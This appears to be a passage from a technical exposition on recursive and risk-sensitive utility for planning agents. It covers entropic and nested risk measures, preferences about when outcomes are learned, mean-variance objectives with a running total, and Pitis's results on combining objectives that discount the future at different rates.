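The resulting straight line applies to uncertainty about the world, not only to a machine that breaks ties with a random number generator, where the assumption may seem harmless. With that straight line, an agent whose rewards and discount factors don't depend on what it knows must also be indifferent to when it learns the result of a medical test.

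### The recursion without this step

If we reject the step, dynamic consistency still tells us that the agent ranks continuations in the same order before and after an action. So

U(s, aΠ) = W(s, a, E[U(s′, Π)]),

where W increases in its last argument. For trajectories, the corresponding equation is u(t·L) = W(t, u(L)). Pitis remarks that his recursion resembles a lemma of Kreps and Porteus but has an affine form, and this is where the difference arises.

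In the cliff example, assuming a straight line meant that staying on the middle path for two steps and then jumping had to be worth 61.25. Without that assumption, the plan could have any value between 0 and 70. A value of 55 would mean that the agent prefers some gambles to resolve before the step, while 65 would mean that it prefers them to resolve afterwards. The designer would also have to specify a whole curve for each state and action, instead of a reward and a discount factor.

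The step is therefore a substantive assumption and should count when we compare how many axioms each theory needs. It is easier to accept for a delivery robot, which has no anxiety to relieve, than for a program that infers people's preferences from their choices, because many subjects in the timing experiments paid for news they couldn't use.

### Risk aversion with an affine recursion

Timing neutrality is not the same as risk neutrality. Suppose an agent adds up its payments without discounting, calls the total R, and maximises the expected value of 1 − exp(−λR) for some positive λ. This curve flattens as R grows, so the agent is risk averse. If r is the present payment and R′ the total of all later ones, then

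1 − exp(−λ(r + R′)) = [1 − exp(−λr)] + exp(−λr)[1 − exp(−λR′)].

This is an affine recursion with a reward of 1 − exp(−λr) and a multiplier of exp(−λr).

With λ = 1, an even chance of 0 or 2 has an expected utility of 0.432, the same as a sure payment of 0.566, although the gamble's average payment is 1. If a sure payment of 1 comes before the gamble, that payment has a reward of 0.632 and a multiplier of 0.368, so the total utility is 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.432 = 0.791. If the gamble is resolved before the payment of 1, the agent averages the utilities of total payments of 1 and 3, which are 0.632 and 0.950, and again gets 0.791.

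The multiplier is 0.368 because a payment of 1 moves the agent to a flatter part of its utility curve, where everything that follows makes less difference to its utility, and not because the agent is impatient. The multiplier is the same for every continuation, so the agent's preferences over continuations don't depend on what it has already received, and it satisfies memorylessness. It violates additivity, which would require a multiplier of 1.

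A loss moves the agent to a steeper part of the curve, so if it loses 1, the multiplier is about 2.72. Pitis allows multipliers above 1, as do Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, but Bowling and colleagues' axiom caps the multiplier at 1. Bowling and colleagues' theorem therefore covers this risk-averse agent when all its payments are gains but excludes it once it can lose money, which seems odd.

### Discounting a certainty equivalent

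For an agent with exponential utility, the certainty equivalent of a random payoff X is

CE(X) = −(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λX)].

Researchers call this the entropic certainty equivalent, or the entropic risk measure. To add discounting, they commonly use the recursion

V = r + βCE(V′),

where V′ is the value from the next state on. This is recursive utility with an exponential φ, so by the curvature test the agent is timing neutral if β = 1 and prefers early resolution if β is below 1.

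Let λ = 1 and β = 0.9, and suppose the only payoff, 0 or 2 with equal odds, arrives two steps from now.

If the coin lands at step one, the agent learns then whether it will get 0 or 2 a step later, which is worth 0 or 1.8 at that point. Today the gamble is worth 0.9 × CE(0 or 1.8) = 0.9 × 0.540, or about 0.486. If the coin lands at step two, the agent evaluates the gamble over the undiscounted amounts and then discounts the result twice, which gives 0.81 × CE(0 or 2) = 0.81 × 0.566, or about 0.459, so it prefers the earlier coin flip.

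The reason is that discounting shrinks risk faster than it shrinks the average. For small risks, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the approximation

CE(X) ≈ E[X] − (λ/2)Var(X).

Multiplying a gamble by 0.9 multiplies its mean by 0.9 but its variance by 0.81. If the coin is flipped early, the agent discounts the gamble before assessing its risk, so the penalty for risk is smaller.

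Discounted to the present, the gamble is between 0 and 1.62 whenever the coin lands. But the recursion values it as if the agent's λ were 1.11 when the coin lands at step one and 1.23 when it lands at step two. In general, the effective coefficient at step n is λ/βⁿ, so the agent is more averse to risks that resolve later. If a payoff of 0 or 2 arrives after ten steps, the gamble is worth 0.283 when the coin lands at step one and 0.197 when it lands at step ten.

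Stanca's local measure of the preference for early news compares risk aversion before and after discounting. For an entropic agent it equals λ(1 − β), so raising λ increases both the agent's risk aversion and its preference for early news. A negative λ makes the agent risk seeking, and it then prefers late news. With λ = −1, the two-step gamble is worth 1.134 if the coin lands early and 1.161 if it lands late.

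### Nested risk measures

The entropic recursion is one of many that assess risk one step at a time. A risk measure turns a random payoff into a single number. A nested risk measure works backward to the present, applying a risk measure at each step to the value from the next step on. A popular choice of risk measure is conditional value-at-risk, which averages the worst outcomes up to some total probability.

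Suppose an agent values a gamble by its average outcome over the worst half of the probability. Someone tosses two fair coins, and the agent gets 0 if both land tails and 1 otherwise. If both coins land in the same step, the worst half consists of a quarter with 0 and a quarter with 1, so the gamble is worth 0.5. If the coins land in separate steps, the agent works backwards. After a first tails, it faces an even chance of 0 or 1, which it values at 0. After a first heads, it has 1 for certain. So at the start it faces an even chance of 0 or 1, and the gamble is worth 0 instead of 0.5.

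This example has no discounting, and a single coin would be worth the same at either step. Like Dillenberger's agent, the agent here dislikes only gradual news. The length of a step therefore matters, as it does in the Kreps–Porteus theory.

An undiscounted entropic agent doesn't have this problem. With λ = 1, it values the two-coin gamble at 0.643 either way. Beiglböck and colleagues show that entropic agents are nearly the only kind that avoid the problem. Their theorem concerns a payoff at a final date. It assumes that adding a sure gain or loss changes the assessment by exactly that amount, and that any chance of a loss counts as a risk. It also assumes time consistency, meaning that assessing a payoff today gives the same number as assessing tomorrow's assessment of it. If the first assessment depends only on the odds over the final payoff, the measure must be entropic with a constant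 λ, with the expected value and the worst case included as limits.

Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer had proved this for an infinite number of dates, and Beiglböck and colleagues show that two periods are enough. If the assessment may also depend on how the information arrives, far more measures qualify. Under a mild continuity condition, they are exactly the nested ones, which can use a different one-step measure for each date.

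The discounted entropic recursion is not an exception to the theorem, because its coefficient rises from date to date when payoffs are measured in today's money. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) considers an agent who applies a coefficient that may change over time directly to the whole remaining payoff. The agent's assessments are time consistent if the coefficient is constant, but a coefficient that only rises or only falls guarantees just a one-sided form of consistency. Nesting gives full consistency even when the coefficient changes, but the agent then has a preference about timing.

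### What this means for planning

Nested measures are popular mainly because they are convenient. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, point out that the recursive form has a Bellman equation and a stationary, deterministic optimal policy. If the agent instead assesses the risk of its total discounted return, there is no obvious Bellman equation, and the best plan may not be time consistent. The recursive form is also quick to solve when the probabilities are known, because each round of calculation multiplies the largest possible error by at most the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, fifty rounds reduce that error to about half a percent of its starting size.

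Learning the odds is much harder. For rewards between 0 and 1, Mortensen and Talebi prove that in the worst case the number of samples an algorithm needs grows exponentially with |λ|/(1 − β). With λ = 1 and β = 0.9, the exponential factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Their upper bound on the samples their own algorithm needs has a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same algorithm more closely and reduce that factor to e¹⁰, which leaves a much smaller gap between the upper and lower bounds.

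Mortensen and Talebi also say that an agent that controls only the risk of its whole trajectory may still enter very dangerous states, as long as that is unlikely enough. They say that assessing risk at every step discourages this. A designer may want that caution in a safety-critical system but may also find it excessive. The two-coin gamble suggests that some of it is a response to how the agent learns the outcome, not to any change in the danger.

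A designer may also get a robot that gives up reward for information it cannot use. Suppose a robot has sent off a parcel that will earn either 0 or 2 after two steps, and nothing it does in the meantime can affect the result. With λ = 1 and β = 0.9, it would give up about 0.028 of immediate reward, or 6% of the gamble's value to it, for a sensor that reveals the result a step early. If the parcel takes ten steps and the sensor reveals the result at step one, the robot would give up 43% of the gamble's value.

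The same thing can happen without a sensor. A programmer might, for convenience, have a simulator draw the result at step one and store it in the state, where the robot can see it. The odds and the available actions stay the same, but the value of sending the parcel rises from 0.459 to 0.486. If another option is worth 0.47, the robot switches from that option to sending the parcel.

For a task that is sure to end, the simplest way to avoid this is not to discount. The entropic recursion is then affine and timing neutral, and the agent is still risk averse. Another way is to assess the discounted return as a whole, which gives 0.513 for the two-step gamble regardless of when the coin lands. The best action may then depend on the date, however.

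A third possibility uses Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's suggestion of treating a discount factor as the chance that the process continues. If the process ends with probability 1 − β after each step, and the agent has exponential utility over the undiscounted total, its utility is

U = [1 − exp(−λr)] + β exp(−λr)E[U′].

This is again an affine recursion, with a multiplier of β exp(−λr). If no payment is negative, every multiplier is at most β, so the usual methods for computing a stationary optimal policy still work. With λ = 1 and β = 0.9, the two-step gamble is worth the same as a certain payment of 0.431 today, whether the coin lands at step one or step two.

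Treating the discount as a risk of losing later rewards suits a robot that might break down at any moment, but it works less well when the designer simply cares less about later rewards, because the agent is averse to that risk. With ordinary discounting, a sure payment of 2 after two steps is worth 1.62 today. This agent values it at 1.21 because it treats the payment as having a 19% chance of never arriving.

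## When must preferences about the future depend on the past?

If an agent assesses the risk of its total return, its best choice may depend on what it has already received. Such an agent violates Markov preference, the condition that its ranking of future prospects doesn't depend on its history. An agent that combines two goals can also violate this condition, even if each goal satisfies it separately.

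### Offsetting earlier luck

One common way to account for risk is to maximise the mean of the total reward minus λ times its variance, where a larger λ means a stronger dislike of variance. Bowling and colleagues give a two-step example. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, say by a fair coin toss. It then chooses a reward of either 0 or 1.

| Second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Value |
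|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − 0.25λ |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.25λ |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Taking the opposite reward always makes the total exactly 1. This policy is worth 1, and always taking 1 is worth 1.5 − 0.25λ, so taking the opposite reward is best when λ is above 2. With λ = 3, always taking 1 is worth 0.75. Choosing at random doesn't help, because it adds variance.

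To offset the coin, the agent has to remember how it landed. But an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the date. So under any Markov reward, some policy that ignores the coin does at least as well as offsetting.

After a lucky toss, this agent throws away a reward of 1 to make its total less variable. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that such an agent may even seek losses after unexpectedly large gains. That is hard to defend for an investor. But they also describe a manufacturer that deposits material on a surface and wants all its components to be similar, so a thin second coat makes sense if the first came out thick.

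The objective also violates dynamic consistency. Once the coin has paid 1, the agent can choose a guaranteed total of 1 or 2. Neither has any variance, so an agent that applies the formula again takes the extra 1. It also takes 1 after an unlucky toss, so it ends up following the policy that was worth only 0.75. The agent already takes into account what it received, but to keep to its plan, it would also have to care that the coin could have paid 0, much as Machina's mother cares about the toss that Benjamin could have won.

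### Adding a running total to the state

The variance of a total R is its average squared distance from its mean. The average squared distance from any other number is larger, so

Var(R) = min over y of E[(R − y)²].

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, use this fact to solve the planning problem. They fix a target y and find the policy that maximises E[R − λ(R − y)²]. They then choose the target with the highest value.

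For a fixed target, the agent needs only one extra number in its state, the target minus the rewards received so far. It subtracts each new reward from this number. If the number is x at the end, the penalty is λx². The agent can then plan backwards from the last step as usual.

Suppose λ = 3 and the target is 1. If the coin pays 0, the remaining target is 1, so taking 1 is worth 1, while taking 0 misses by 1 and is worth −3. If the coin pays 1, the remaining target is 0, so taking 0 is worth 0 and taking 1 is worth 1 − 3 = −2. The agent therefore takes 1 when the coin pays 0 and 0 when it pays 1, and the value at the start is ½(0 + 1) + ½(1 + 0) = 1. With a target of 1.5, the agent would always take 1, for a value of 0.75. No target gives more than 1.

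Finding the best target can be difficult. Xia and Yu propose an algorithm that finds the best policy for the current target, resets the target to the mean of that policy, and repeats. In this example, if the algorithm starts with "always 1", it sets the target to 1.5, finds "always 1" again, and stops at 0.75. In general, they prove only that the algorithm reaches a local optimum. They also give a condition under which it finds the best policy, and show that the classic problem of choosing a portfolio over several periods meets that condition.

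An agent that maximises the expected utility of its total usually needs to know its running total, even if it has no target. Suppose its utility is the square root of the total. If it has nothing so far, it prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0, because the expected utilities are 2 and 1.58. If it already has 90, it prefers the gamble, with an expected utility of 9.74 against 9.70 for the sure 4. This agent satisfies independence and keeps to its plans, but its ranking of the same two futures depends on its past.

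*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no Markov reward can express any of the standard risk-averse utility functions, and gives this dependence on past reward as the intuition. Exponential utility is one of these functions, but a Markov reward can express it if the discount factor can vary. As the affine recursion for exponential utility showed, a multiplier that depends on the latest reward then replaces the running total.

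The running total is enough for many other objectives. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to replace any policy that uses the whole history with one that uses only the current state and the total so far. At each combination of state and total, the new policy takes each action as often as the original does on average. Both policies then give the same odds for each combination at every date. So an agent that cares only about the odds of its final total never needs to remember more than the running total, although it may have to randomise.

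The extra number can make the problem much larger. If rewards are whole numbers from −10 to 10 and there are 100 steps, the total can take 2,001 values, so each original state may become 2,001 states. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove that finding a policy with a high enough mean and a low enough variance is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP. In their proof, the process has a 50% chance of ending immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent goes through a list of numbers and either gains or loses each one. It can avoid all variance only by making the gains and losses cancel, for example by gaining 3 and 5 and losing 8. Deciding whether a long list allows this is a well-known hard problem.

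### Work and play

Pitis gives an example in which the past matters even though the agent faces no risk. Each day an agent either works or plays. A day of play has a reward of 0.5, which the agent multiplies by 0.5 for each day of delay because it cares mostly about pleasure today. A day of work has a reward of 0.3, which it multiplies by 0.9 for each day of delay because the benefits of work come later. The agent adds up the two discounted returns.

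| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing today adds 0.5 and gives up a day of work worth 0.3. Seen from today, playing tomorrow adds only 0.25 and gives up work worth 0.27. So the agent decides to play today and work from tomorrow on. But when tomorrow comes, the values are again 0.5 and 0.3, so it plays again and postpones work by another day. Each day the agent chooses the plan worth 3.20, and it ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.00, the least of the four plans.

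As the delay t grows, 0.5^t shrinks much faster than 0.9^t, so work gets a growing share of the weight in the agent's preferences about the future. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) uses sums of several fixed discount factors to approximate more general attitudes to delay, and finds the same shift in weights. A stationary policy that always chooses what looks best at the moment goes back to the initial weights at every step. To avoid this, the agent has to include the elapsed time in its state.

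### Why the discount factors must be equal

Pitis proves that no method of combining the objectives avoids the problem if the following conditions must hold and there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. Each objective and the combined preference must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency. The combination must also satisfy Pareto indifference, which means that it is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. Finally, the method must work for any set of objectives, and each objective must make some difference.

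The proof starts from a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. If the separate and combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference, the combined value must be a weighted sum,

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂,

with the same weights in every state. The agent that procrastinates uses a weight of 1 for each objective, but other weights lead to the same contradiction.

We can see the contradiction by comparing "play once, then work forever" with two gambles. The first gamble is an even chance of playing forever or working forever, which gives 0.5 for play and 1.5 for work. The plan also gives 0.5 for play, but it gives 2.7 for work, which is 1.2 more than the gamble. If both start a day later, after the same action today, their play values are still equal and the difference in work shrinks to 1.08. Only work affects the comparison, so the combined discount factor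 must be 1.08/1.2 = 0.9.

The second gamble is a 90% chance of working forever and a 10% chance of playing forever, which is worth 0.1 in play and 2.7 in work. The plan is worth the same in work and 0.4 more in play. After a day's delay, the difference in play shrinks to 0.2, so the combined discount factor must be 0.5, which contradicts the earlier result that it must be 0.9.

If all the objectives had the same discount factors, an ordinary weighted sum would work, so one could impose a single discount factor on everyone. Pitis raises the possibility that some discount factor is objectively correct, but leaves the question open. In his example, a robot serves a married couple, Alice and Bob. There is no reason to expect them to be equally patient, so the robot would have to overrule at least one of them to impose a single discount factor.

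### Letting each weight shrink

The proof uses the same weights before and after the action. Pitis traces this to Markov preference, although none of his axioms mentions it. If the agent ranks historical prospects instead, the weights can depend on what has happened. He proves that all the conditions can then hold, and gives a simple rule for updating the weights. After action a in state s, the weight of objective i becomes

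wᵢ × γᵢ(s, a).

Each objective's weight shrinks by its own discount factor. If play and work both start with a weight of 1, their weights on the second day are 0.5 and 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent works, as it planned.

To follow the rule, the agent has to add only one number per objective to its state. Storing the entire history would require far more resources, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

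The agent in this example only needs to know the date, although Pitis explains the example by saying that it must remember having played. Both actions have the same discount factors, so the weights depend only on how many days have passed, and an agent that worked by mistake on the first day would still work on the second. Its past actions would matter if the discount factors depended on the action, as they do for the agent on the cliff.

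### What the shrinking weights cost

The first drawback is that the agent's first-day preferences determine every choice. On any later day, an agent that started afresh would assign a value of 3.20 to playing once and then working, but only 3.00 to working forever. The rule makes the agent work anyway. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship.

The effect is stronger when the objectives belong to different people. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) has an example in which Alice and Bob receive the same rewards but have per-step discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3, respectively. Under the rule, Bob's weight would halve relative to Alice's at every step and be less than a thousandth of hers after ten. Bob hardly minds at first because he cares little about distant rewards, but he may mind a great deal when they arrive.

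Pitis considers sharing the power more widely by treating each date as a separate generation and giving each some weight. If there are infinitely many generations and their utilities are bounded, the weights must shrink towards zero, so a finite number of early generations still decide the future. One could also ignore dates and choose the stationary policy with the best long-run average value. In the example, the agent would then work forever, but playing on the first day would raise that day's value from 3.00 to 3.20 without lowering any later day's value.

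The second drawback is that the agent can no longer compare values across starting states, because each history has its own utility scale. Pitis used the veil of ignorance for such comparisons, but it relied on Markov preference. A designer therefore cannot use these values to decide which state to start a machine in.

Third, the axioms don't determine the combined discount factor. They require only that each objective's new weight times the combined discount factor equal its old weight times its own discount factor. The table shows three ways to satisfy this after one day, if play and work start with weights of 0.5 each.

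| Method | Combined discount factor | Play's weight | Work's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the weights only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Use the highest individual factor | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Keep the sum of the weights at 1 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The ratio of the weights is the same in each row, so all three methods lead to the same choices. They differ in how much a unit of value tomorrow is worth today. Pitis regards this as a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

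### Discounting the past

As a compromise, Pitis proposes that the agent gradually forget its old weights. With γ as the combined discount factor and a number η from 0 to 1, the update becomes

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight,

where the fresh weight is the one the agent would use if it started today. He calls this historical discounting. If η = 1, the first day decides everything, and if η = 0, every day starts afresh.

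In the work-and-play example with fresh weights of 1 and γ = 0.9, work's weight stays at 1, so the agent plays whenever play's weight is above 0.6. If η is above 0.9, play's weight falls below 0.6 by the second day, so the agent plays once and then works forever. With η = 0.8, it plays twice before working forever. With η = 0.5, play's weight never falls below 0.69, so the agent procrastinates forever.

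The choice of γ now affects behaviour. With γ = 1, the agent plays only once if η is above about 0.91, and not otherwise. When fresh weights are added to old ones, the size of the old weights matters as well as their ratio. The compromise therefore depends on a number that the axioms do not determine.

Historical discounting is most useful when preferences change. In Pitis's example, the agent's taste changes over the first ten days from constant play to occasional play. It discounts occasional play by 0.9 and enjoys it only after nine days without play.

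| η | What the agent does | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the agent loses only 0.002 by its first-day preferences, because they give little weight to what happens after fifty days, and its later preferences eventually guide its choices. But the agent no longer satisfies dynamic consistency exactly, and no axiom determines how quickly it should let go of its old preferences.

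### The smallest sufficient memory

In these examples, the modeller decides what to add to the state, such as a running total or a set of weights. For problems with a finite number of dates, Haskell instead uses the agent's preferences to derive what to add. He starts from a ranking of historical prospects that includes comparisons between different histories, such as whether the same plan is better after a trauma or after a success.

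He merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the agent considers every future plan exactly as good after one as after the other, and the histories remain equivalent whatever happens next. The second condition is stricter than requiring the agent to rank the plans in the same order after both histories. Each group of merged histories becomes one preference-augmented state.

We can apply this to the variance example if we fix the target, as Xia and Yu do. The original objective violates dynamic consistency, one of Haskell's axioms. Suppose two coins each pay 0 or 1 before the agent makes its choice, and the physical state at that point doesn't show how they landed. The possible payment histories are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). After (0, 1) and (1, 0), the remaining target is the same, so every plan has the same value after both, and this stays true whatever reward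 comes next. These two histories therefore merge, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) remain separate.

With ten coins, the 1,024 possible histories reduce to 11 groups, one for each possible total. The running total can therefore be derived from the conditions rather than guessed. It is also the smallest addition that works, since no coarser grouping does. An agent that also remembered the order of the payments would store more information without planning any better.

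The groups depend only on the agent's preferences. If past spending limits what the agent can afford, the agent must also keep track of its remaining money, even if money has no effect on its preferences.

A single remembered number can also affect an agent in more than one way. In one of Haskell's examples, the agent remembers its anxiety, which is the probability it assigns to a disaster. Suppose this probability moves a fifth of the way towards 100% after a disaster and a fifth of the way towards 0% after a normal year. An agent that starts at 10% is then at 28% after one disaster. Higher anxiety makes the agent more pessimistic about the future and the present less pleasant. Someone who sees only the agent's choices may be unable to tell how much of its caution comes from its beliefs and how much from its dislike of being anxious.
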